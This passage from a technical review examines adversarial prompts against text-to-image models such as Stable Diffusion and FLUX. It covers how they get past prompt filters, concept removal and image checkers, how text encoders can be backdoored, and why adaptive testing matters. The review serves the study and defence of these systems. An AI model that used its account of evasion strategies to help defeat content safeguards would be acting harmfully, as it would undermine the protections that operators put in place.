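The CLIP scores are almost identical, but the success rates range from 43 to 67 per cent. Across all the methods in the study, CLIP and the detector still rank the strongest and weakest attacks in the same order. CLIP can distinguish a strong attack from a useless one, but small differences in its score are weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

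A judge is independent only if it wasn't used in the attack's search. Maus and colleagues graded with ResNet18, which has no connection to CLIP but wasn't independent because it had also guided their search.

Even an independent detector recognises only the objects on its list. A standard detector trained on the COCO photographs recognises 80 kinds of object. It can find a bird but cannot tell a toucan from a rooster, and it has no labels for a vampire, a watercolour style or a person walking "happily". It also can't check whether the brick wall behind the car is still in the image, unless "wall" is one of its categories. If an attack turns the car into a shapeless lump of metal, the detector may find no car where a person would see a badly drawn one.

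For entity swapping, where the scene matters as much as the object, using a detector for the nouns and either people or a model like InstructBLIP for the rest would measure success better than any of these alone.

### Beyond Stable Diffusion 2.1

Nearly all of the evidence in the table comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, models that each have a single text encoder, a CLIP network. Recent work still mostly uses these models. Xia and colleagues mention FLUX in the introduction to their 2025 paper but attack only Stable Diffusion 1.4. Shahgir and colleagues acknowledge that models with other architectures may not have the asymmetry they found.

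The closest thing to a test on SDXL, which has two CLIP encoders, is in *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025). Like QF-Attack, the paper's attack lowers the similarity between the text embeddings of the original and altered prompts, and never runs the image generator during the search. For SDXL, it lowers the average similarity over the two encoders. It changes, inserts or deletes one or more characters anywhere in the prompt, but may not create new English words.

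The attack worked on SDXL, where two edits produced completely different images for two of the first five COCO captions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also scored a larger set of images with a smaller CLIP model that was not attacked. This is better than scoring them with the attacked model, but a related model may still share some of its errors.

They then retrained the text encoders so that an altered caption would produce nearly the same vector as the original caption had produced before retraining. With the retrained encoders, SDXL's images matched their captions clearly better under attack. Since the image generator was unchanged, the encoders' sensitivity must be at least part of the cause of such failures.

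A separate experiment suggests that larger CLIP encoders are no safer than smaller ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used 1,000 COCO captions to search for the matching photographs, then edited the captions to move their embeddings closer to that of an unrelated text. The table shows how often the right photograph ranked first.

| Encoder | No edits | One edit | Two edits | Two edits, retrained encoders |
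|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, as in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49.1% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 40.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, as in version 2.1 | 58.6% | 47.8% | 39.3% | 49.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 60.6% | 47.9% | 37.5% | 48.7% |

Two edits reduced the number of correct results from each original encoder by 33 to 38 per cent, with no clear trend by size. However, these edits changed the caption's own words, and in CAHS-Attack such edits did far more damage than an added suffix. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also left out attacks that add or replace whole tokens, because these often change what a sentence means. So their work doesn't show whether a four-token suffix would work on SDXL, or whether the retrained encoders would resist one.

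Stable Diffusion 3 adds a third text encoder, T5-XXL, to its two CLIP encoders. T5 has its own vocabulary, so it splits a string of CLIP tokens into different pieces. Its encoder also has no causal mask, so a suffix can change the vectors for the prompt's own words, which is impossible in CLIP and could make the suffix stronger. T5 was trained on text alone and has no matching image encoder, so MMP-Attack and Zhang and colleagues' matching loss can't use it to compare the prompt with a picture. Methods that compare two texts, such as QF-Attack and entity swapping, would still work in principle, but their search would also have to include T5's output.

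Backdoor attacks provide some evidence of how much CLIP still matters in such a model. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) studies these attacks, in which the attacker changes the text encoders' weights in advance so that a trigger in the prompt produces the attacker's content. In Stable Diffusion 3, altering one encoder was not enough to replace an image's whole content. Altering both CLIP encoders succeeded in 70 per cent of cases, and altering T5 as well raised this to 98 per cent. Altering the two CLIP encoders was enough to change the image's style (100 per cent success) or the action in it (76 per cent).

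CLIP therefore strongly influences the image even alongside an unaltered T5. But a backdoor gives the attacker much more control than a suffix. Someone who can rewrite an encoder's weights can train it to produce almost any vector, while a suffix is limited to vectors that real tokens can produce. So the 70 per cent figure is probably too high for an attack that adds tokens and influences only the CLIP encoders.

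FLUX also uses T5, and *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that attacks which succeed on Stable Diffusion often fail on FLUX, partly because T5's embeddings capture the meaning of whole sentences while CLIP's depend more on individual words. If a model uses a language model as its only text encoder, a copy of CLIP no longer gives an attacker any part of the target model. Strings found using CLIP would have to transfer to a different encoder, and transfer was already unreliable between the CLIP encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. An attacker could still download the new encoder if its developer publishes it. Many language models also process text from left to right, so a suffix would again leave the vectors for the earlier words unchanged.

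A limited search of preprints found no direct test of QF-Attack, MMP-Attack or entity swapping on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX or any later model, though such tests may exist. An untargeted test would be fairly easy to set up by averaging the similarity over all three of Stable Diffusion 3's text encoders, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues did with two encoders.

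## Prompt filters, concept removal and image checkers under adversarial prompts

An adversarial string can change an image without defeating a safety measure, as when QF-Attack stops a model from drawing a requested car. To get forbidden content out of a protected service, a prompt has to pass the filter, make the model draw the content despite any concept removal, and produce an image that the checker accepts. If the chances of success at these three steps were 80, 50 and 30 per cent, and independent of each other, the prompt would succeed 12 per cent of the time.

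Studies of attacks that turn one object into another have mostly tested only whether the image changes. MMP-Attack and the attack by Zhang and colleagues excluded words related to the target, but this imitates a filter rather than testing a real one. Yang and colleagues included examples from DALL-E 3, a commercial service, but a request for a bird contains nothing for its safety measures to block.

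Other researchers have searched for prompts that make a model produce nudity or violence. Four released collections of such prompts, named after the methods that found them, are now standard tests: Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, found that these prompts produced nudity in 66 to 95 per cent of images from an unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three of the collections still did so in 49 to 68 per cent of images from Stable Diffusion 3. Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, describe MMA-Diffusion as designed to get past both prompt filters and image checkers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, mention an attack on safety measures that uses a prefix, but give no success rate.

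These results cover adversarial prompts in general, not only suffixes and prefixes. MMA-Diffusion, for example, replaces a readable prompt with a nearly meaningless one. The Stable Diffusion 3 figures don't show how much the unusual tokens contribute, because some of the prompts may also ask for the content in ordinary words.

### Checking the words or the embedding

The simplest prompt filter is a list of banned words. A filter that bans "car" by matching those letters anywhere in the text blocks "a red car" but also "a scarf on a carpet", and it lets "a red sedan" through. An adversarial string can avoid every word on the list, because an attacker can search for any tokens that have the right effect on the text encoder.

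An adversarial string that avoids the word "car" must still give the image generator an embedding that produces a car. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for banned concepts in the embedding. It also uses a list, but it compares each entry with the prompt by meaning rather than by spelling.

For each banned concept, Latent Guard passes the concept and the prompt through the model's own text encoder. A small added network then applies cross-attention, in which the concept supplies the queries and the prompt's vectors supply the keys and values. With "car" as the concept and "a car beside a brick wall" as the prompt, most of the weight should go to the vectors that carry information about the car. The result is a single vector for the prompt, h_p, which the filter compares with a vector for the concept, h_c. It blocks the prompt if, for any concept on the list,

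1 − cos(h_c, h_p) < γ

where γ is a threshold that the operator sets. A higher threshold blocks more unsafe prompts and more innocent ones.

To teach the added network which differences between prompts matter, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts around 578 harmful concepts and then rewrite each prompt without the concept. A harmless equivalent would be "a car beside a brick wall" and "a bench beside a brick wall". Training moves the vector for the first prompt towards "car" and the vector for the second away from it. The network can't use the brick wall to tell the prompts apart because it appears in both.

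Removing the rewritten prompts lowered the area under the curve (AUC) from 90.8 to 58.7 per cent. AUC is the share of random pairs in which an unsafe adversarial prompt is rated more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with a word list and a seven-billion-parameter language model asked to classify each prompt. The figures give each filter's accuracy, the share of all prompts, safe and unsafe, that it classified correctly.

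| How the unsafe prompts express the concept | Word list | Language model | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 0.805 | 0.747 | 0.868 |
| By a synonym | 0.549 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| By an MMA-Diffusion string | 0.587 | 0.867 | 0.829 |
| By a Ring-A-Bell string | 0.687 | 0.793 | 0.870 |
| By a SneakyPrompt string | 0.528 | 0.718 | 0.806 |
| By a P4D string | 0.582 | 0.788 | 0.801 |

The word list's accuracy figures make it look more effective than it is. If half of the prompts are safe, a filter that blocks nothing has an accuracy of 0.5, so a filter that scores 0.528 is close to useless. There may also have been more safe prompts than unsafe ones. In a separate test, image detectors flagged 1,178 images from the MMA-Diffusion prompts, or 22.1 per cent, which implies about 5,330 prompts. The original set had 8,172 safe prompts. If the test kept all of them, a filter that blocked nothing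 would score 0.61, slightly more than the word list's 0.587.

The word list also blocks some safe prompts. Its accuracy is only 0.805 when the unsafe prompts name the concept, although the language model that wrote them was told to include the exact word. If it always did, the word list caught every unsafe prompt, and all of its errors came from blocking 39 per cent of the safe ones.

The language model did better on MMA-Diffusion strings than on prompts that name the concept. Liu and colleagues attribute its performance to large-scale training, but that doesn't explain why garbled text was easier to classify than plain text. The model may simply treat garbled text as suspicious, in which case it would also block harmless prompts that contain it. The language model took 0.383 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard's extra computation took about one millisecond for 578 concepts.

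None of these attacks was designed to avoid Latent Guard. Liu and colleagues generated new strings with each method, but they ran the searches against CLIP. With MMA-Diffusion, they searched for a string with the same embedding as the original prompt. Latent Guard takes that embedding as input, so the better such an attack works, the easier it should be for the filter to detect. An adapted attack would have to produce the content while keeping the filter's score low, and the published accuracies don't show how difficult that is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could use the released weights to design attacks against Latent Guard itself.

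The filter's accuracy also depends on its list of concepts. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the list, accuracy on an independent collection of prompts fell from 0.794 to 0.548. An operator can add a concept without retraining, and accuracy on adversarial prompts was almost the same (0.819) for 145 concepts that the network had never seen. However, the filter needs retraining for each text encoder. With the encoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1, its accuracy on MMA-Diffusion strings was 0.702 instead of 0.829.

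### Added tokens as a defence

A service can try to make a suspicious prompt harmless instead of blocking it. In PromptSan, a method by Xie and colleagues, a text classifier first checks whether the prompt is unsafe. If it is, the system appends a learned suffix of 20 vectors that steers the image generator away from the unsafe content.

The training resembles the attacks in earlier sections, but with the opposite goal. Xie and colleagues add the suffix to a batch of unsafe prompts, generate images and score them with an image classifier. They use the gradient of that score to find the ten vectors in the suffix that affect it most. They then adjust those ten so that the text classifier rates the whole prompt as safer, and repeat the procedure.

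The operator of an image service can pass any vectors to the model as a suffix, not just those of real tokens. This makes the search for a suffix much easier than it is for an attacker, who has to type text.

I2P is a collection of human-written prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. On 4,703 of these prompts, the suffix reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 659 to 38, and a prefix trained in the same way reduced it to 45. Xie and colleagues conclude that position makes no significant difference. Their conclusion has even stronger support if armpits, bellies and feet, which account for 295 of the original detections, are excluded. Of the remaining 364, the suffix left 13 and the prefix 12.

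This result may not carry over to typed text, where position matters because of CLIP's causal mask. The paper describes attaching the suffix vectors to the prompt before the text encoder processes it during training, but to the encoder's output when the system handles a new prompt. If they are attached to the output, the mask does not affect them, and a prefix and a suffix should work about equally well because cross-attention ignores the order of the text vectors.

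The timing of the intervention matters more. Xie and colleagues generated images in 100 steps, counting down from 100. When they added the suffix at step 100, the images lost some fine texture and colour. When they added it at step 60 or later, it was too weak to remove the content completely. They chose step 80, which is early enough to influence the image's layout.

A second version of PromptSan adjusts the most harmful tokens in the prompt instead of adding a suffix. Alone, it left 43 detections, but when Xie and colleagues added the suffix first and then adjusted the tokens, the number rose to 201. They suggest that the suffix misleads the text classifier, so the adjustment doesn't work properly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the suffix alone left only 38 detections and should still have had its effect. The published pseudocode generates the final image from the prompt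 without the suffix, which would explain the result if the actual program did the same.

The tests on I2P don't show how well PromptSan works against adversarial prompts. PromptSan applies the suffix only if the text classifier flags the prompt, so the suffix would not help against a string that the classifier misses. Xie and colleagues also found the protection weaker for violence than for nudity.

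### Removing a concept from the model

One approach to concept removal, weight editing, changes the matrices that turn each text vector into a key and a value for cross-attention. To remove cars, for example, the editor could replace such a matrix W with a new matrix W′ that satisfies, as closely as possible,

W′ · v(car) = W · v(road)

W′ · v = W · v for the words to keep

where v(car) is the text vector for "car". The image generator then receives the key and value for a road when the prompt asks for a car. A formula gives the best W′ directly, so weight editing needs much less computation than retraining.

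The edit is vulnerable because it targets only the vectors that the editor chose. Suppose text vectors have three numbers, the vector for "car" is (1, 0, 0), and the generator also draws a car for (0, 0, 1), which is not the vector of any ordinary word. An edit for the first vector can leave the second one untouched, and an adversarial search may find a string whose vector is close to the second. RECE, a newer editing method, looks for vectors that still produce the concept, edits those as well and repeats the process.

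The repetition didn't always help. Choi and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 4 to 10 per cent of the time against RECE, compared with 12 to 16 per cent against UCE, the method RECE extends. But RECE did worse than UCE on the other three prompt collections, and 69.5 per cent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still produced nudity.

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, shift the text embedding without changing the model's weights. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each text vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it converts the vector's 768 numbers into the strengths of 3,072 features, sets all but the 32 strongest to zero and reconstructs the vector from those 32. This limit encourages features that each have one recognisable meaning.

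To remove a concept, Kim and Ghadiyaram encode a short description of it and add the result to the prompt's embedding with a negative weight:

steered embedding = x + D(λ · E(x_C))

Here x is the embedding of the prompt, x_C is the embedding of the concept's description, and E and D are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder. The shift is three times as large at λ = −0.3 as at λ = −0.1, so the operator can use λ to adjust how strongly the method suppresses the concept.

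The added term is the same for every prompt, so the method doesn't have to recognise adversarial prompts, but it also shifts ordinary ones. An attacker who knew the shift could look for a prompt that still works after it. The adversarial prompts in the main comparison came from existing collections, and nobody had optimised them against this shift.

Kim and Ghadiyaram report an average attack success rate of 4.28 per cent over the four collections, down from 87.05 per cent without protection. MACE, an older method that combines weight editing with training, cut the rate to 1.68 per cent, but it also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary prompts from 31.3 to 28.7, while the steered model scored 30.8. (These papers multiply CLIP scores by 100.) The steering method also did well on I2P, but Kim and Ghadiyaram had trained the autoencoder on those prompts.

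### Guidance that adapts to the image

Choi and colleagues intervene during denoising. They build on negative guidance, which uses the image generator's own idea of the unwanted concept:

adjusted prediction = prompt − λ × (unwanted − empty)

Each word stands for the noise the network predicts when given that text. The bracket gives the direction of the unwanted concept, and the sampler subtracts some of it at every step. If λ is fixed, a low value fails to stop adversarial prompts, and a high value damages images that never contained the concept.

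Concept Removal Guidance therefore estimates at each step how strongly the concept is present:

presence = ‖prompt − empty‖² − ‖prompt − unwanted‖²

The presence score is high when the prompt's prediction is far from the empty prompt's and close to the unwanted concept's. Suppose the concept is a car, and the network predicts only two numbers, (0, 0) for the empty prompt and (1, 0) for "car". A prompt with a prediction of (0.9, 0.2) has a score of 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, and one with (0.1, 0.9) has a score of 0.82 − 1.62 = −0.80.

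If the presence exceeds a threshold, the method makes the smallest change that brings it down to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it would change the first prediction to (0.6, 0.2) and leave the second unchanged. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the correction by 1.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which would change the first prediction to (0.36, 0.2) instead. The full score also depends on earlier steps.

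This calculation doesn't check the words of the prompt, so a meaningless string still raises the presence if it leads the network to predict nearly the same noise as the unwanted concept does. The method can still fail if the image shows the content in a way the operator's description doesn't cover.

With Concept Removal Guidance, the network makes three predictions per step instead of two, which increases the time per image from 3.20 to 4.80 seconds on an Nvidia L40S. Choi and colleagues compared the images it produced from ordinary prompts with those from the unprotected model. The FID between the two sets was 36, against 52 to 67 for the other defences tested, so Concept Removal Guidance changed ordinary images the least. Lowering the threshold from 30 to 0 reduced the success rate of MMA-Diffusion prompts from 16.4 to 7.9 per cent, but raised the FID to 52.

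### Training with rewards

ForceForget retrains part of the image generator with reinforcement learning. It generates images from a few unsafe words, assigns each image a reward and gradually adjusts the generator's weights to increase the reward. One part of the reward comes from an image classifier and is higher when the image looks safer.

That reward alone would allow the model to draw any harmless picture, even one unrelated to the prompt. Han and Li therefore caption each image with another network, delete unsafe words from the caption and use CLIP to measure how well the image matches what remains. They also reward a match with a fixed caption about a clothed person. When they used only the safety reward, the CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell from 31.1 after ten rounds of training to 29.8 after fifty. With only the caption reward, the model kept its score but still produced nudity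 for about 6 per cent of the unsafe prompts.

ForceForget also adds a small trainable layer that processes the last four of the 77 text vectors. For a short prompt, these are padding vectors, which carry information from the whole prompt, so the layer can act on that information without changing the vectors for the prompt's words.

The table shows the attack success rates that each paper reports for its own method on nudity, without and with the defence.

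| Prompts | Concept Steerers | Concept Removal Guidance | ForceForget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 88% → 7% | 92% → 2% | 100% → 0% |
| P4D | 99% → 2% | 85% → 3% | 63% → 0.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 96% → 6% | 95% → 16% | 100% → 0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 70% → 2% | 66% → 6% | – |
| CLIP score, ordinary prompts | 31.3 → 30.8 | 31.1 → 30.9 | 31.3 → 30.5 |

ForceForget's figures are the lowest, and only one of its 272 P4D images showed nudity. The paper's text describes complete success on P4D, but its table doesn't support this. Han and Li used one classifier for training and a different detector for the results, so the model can't have scored well just by exploiting the detector's errors, unless the classifier makes the same ones.

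ForceForget degrades ordinary images more than some older methods do. It raised the FID, where lower is better, from 19.59 to 26.73, while RECE raised it only to 22.12. Training took 12 hours of GPU time, but generating an image takes no longer than before. The added layer can't be used with FLUX without further changes, because FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers.

Stable Diffusion can start from an existing picture instead of pure noise, and Han and Li also tested removal methods with starting pictures that contained nudity. Five older methods produced a safe image in only 8 to 29 per cent of cases, while ForceForget did so in 96.4 per cent. A defence that mainly blocks the link from words to images offers little protection when the unsafe content comes from a picture.

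### Judging the pixels

An image checker examines only the finished picture, so it gives the same result for "a photo of a car" and a string of meaningless tokens if both produce the same pixels. This is an advantage over a prompt filter, because an attacker can express a request in many ways, but the attack succeeds only if the forbidden content is visible in the image.

*Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that an innocent-looking prompt can lead to nudity without mentioning it. A text-based defence has to anticipate such prompts, whereas an image-based one can check what they produce.

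A checker at the end can only reject the image, after the service has spent the computing time. Meng and colleagues check the image while the model is still generating it. The half-finished grid contains too much noise to judge, but the network's noise prediction allows an estimate of the final image:

estimated image = (current grid − b × predicted noise) / a

Here a and b are the known shares of image and noise at that step. For example, if a is 0.6, b is 0.8, a number in the grid is 0.9 and the network predicts a noise value of 0.75, the estimate is (0.9 − 0.8 × 0.75)/0.6, or 0.5.

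Concept Corrector applies a detector to this estimate at two points. The earlier check can find objects and bodies, whose outlines appear first, and the later one can find details such as a painter's style. If the detector finds an unwanted concept, the remaining steps use modified cross-attention to replace it with something harmless. This replacement is limited to the affected part of the image after the earlier check but applies to the whole image after the later one.

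Meng and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ordinary prompts and with adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell. They report that most of the six concepts they tried to remove, including objects and painting styles, appeared in under 5 per cent of images. Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts that express a concept strongly, not for images that this detector misses.

An image checker doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt, but it recognises only the content its developers planned for and may be vulnerable to someone who knows what it looks for. Han and Li note that Stable Diffusion's checker covers 17 predefined concepts, and that other researchers bypassed it after working out how it operates.

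Generated images may also differ from the photographs a detector was trained on, a problem Liu and colleagues warn of with Q16 and NudeNet, two common detectors. These detectors flagged only 23 per cent of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the study's unsafe prompts. Some of the other images were probably harmless, because an unsafe prompt doesn't always produce an unsafe image, but without human labels we can't tell how many unsafe images the detectors missed.

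These mistakes also affect the evidence on concept removal, since the attack success rates above come from NudeNet. A defence that made nudity harder for NudeNet to recognise, without removing it, would look successful. Having people label a random sample of the images that NudeNet passed would show how often this happens. Choi and colleagues asked 30 people to judge images, but they were testing the removal of an artist's style. Participants recognised Van Gogh's style in 84 per cent of images before removal and 26 per cent after. The estimate from GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, was only 10 per cent after removal.

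An attacker who controls only the prompt can't edit individual pixels to fool an image checker, so they would need a prompt that produces an image people consider unsafe but the checker passes. Such a prompt is probably harder to find than one that gets past a word list, though none of the results here measure how much harder. The checker also protects only systems whose operator keeps it running, and people who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers can turn it off.

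Liu and colleagues recommend using a word list, Latent Guard, safer sampling and an image checker in sequence. This makes sense because the safety measures examine different things. But if the same prompts tend to get past all of them, the combination gives less protection than it would if their failures were independent.

### What old prompts can and can't test

A fixed test runs a defence on existing prompts, while an adaptive test searches for new ones with the defence in place. The difference matters because the prompts in the standard collections worked against earlier models and defences. A new defence may block all of them and still miss others that an adaptive test would find.

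This difference can be hard to see from a collection's name. Han and Li describe P4D as a method that uses full access to a protected model to find prompts that evade its safety measures. Running P4D on a new defence would be an adaptive test, while reusing the prompts it found for earlier models is a fixed test, but a results table can label both "P4D". Han and Li used 1,557 previously released prompts, and Choi and colleagues also used existing collections.

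Choi and colleagues partly fitted Concept Removal Guidance to the prompts they then used to test it. They chose the words that describe nudity to the model by measuring how strongly each one registered in images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion prompts, and they chose at least one setting by comparing results on three of the collections. Ring-A-Bell played no part in these choices, so the low success rate of its prompts is better evidence of how well the method blocks nudity. For violence, the method reduced the success of Ring-A-Bell prompts from over 96 per cent to between 25 and 30 per cent, so the protection depends a lot on the concept.

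The same defence can get very different results even on fixed tests. The table compares the three papers' results on MMA-Diffusion prompts, all with Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAFREE filters the prompt's embedding without changing any weights, and ESD retrains the model.

| Defence | Kim and Ghadiyaram | Choi and colleagues | Han and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 94.9% | 100% |
| ESD | 12.7% | 24.2% | 3.7% |
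| RECE | 13.3% | 69.5% | 26.9% |
| SAFREE | 36.4% | 61.1% | 28.2% |
| MACE | 0.5% | 12.7% | 0.1% |

RECE stops most of the attacks in one paper and fails on most of them in another. Results often differ more between papers than between the new methods, so ranking Concept Steerers, Concept Removal Guidance and ForceForget by their published success rates would be a mistake.

The sampler is one possible cause. When Choi and colleagues switched samplers, the success rate against ordinary negative guidance rose from 45.3 to 59.8 per cent on the same prompts. Random seeds, the exact version of each defence and the rule for counting a detection could also contribute. Results differ even without adversarial prompts or a defence. Using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same detector threshold, Xie and colleagues counted 659 exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts, while Han and Li counted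 810.

A fixed collection of prompts is still useful for finding weak defences. If 69.5 per cent of old prompts get through, nobody needs to design a new attack to show a problem. A shared collection can also show which of two defences stops more known attacks, as long as one team tests both under the same conditions.

ForceForget had no failures on 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, so its failure rate on more prompts drawn at random from the same source would probably be below 0.3 per cent. That estimate doesn't apply to an attacker, who keeps searching until a prompt works and can use what they know about the defence to guide the search.

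Even when the average success rate is low, an attacker who tries many prompts may still succeed. With Concept Removal Guidance, 2.6 per cent of P4D prompts still succeeded. If each new prompt independently had that chance, someone who tried 50 would have a 73 per cent chance of at least one success. The number of prompts or the computing time needed for one success is a more relevant measure against such an attacker than the average rate.

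An adaptive test would measure this by giving the search access to the defence and the same budget as on the unprotected model. For concept removal, the search would run on the modified model. For a combined system, it would also have to account for the filter and the image checker. A success rate that stayed low even after a long search would be much better evidence of robustness than the same rate on old prompts, though a stronger search might still succeed. Choi and colleagues warn that their method may remain vulnerable to adaptive prompts and describe it as one layer of protection among several.
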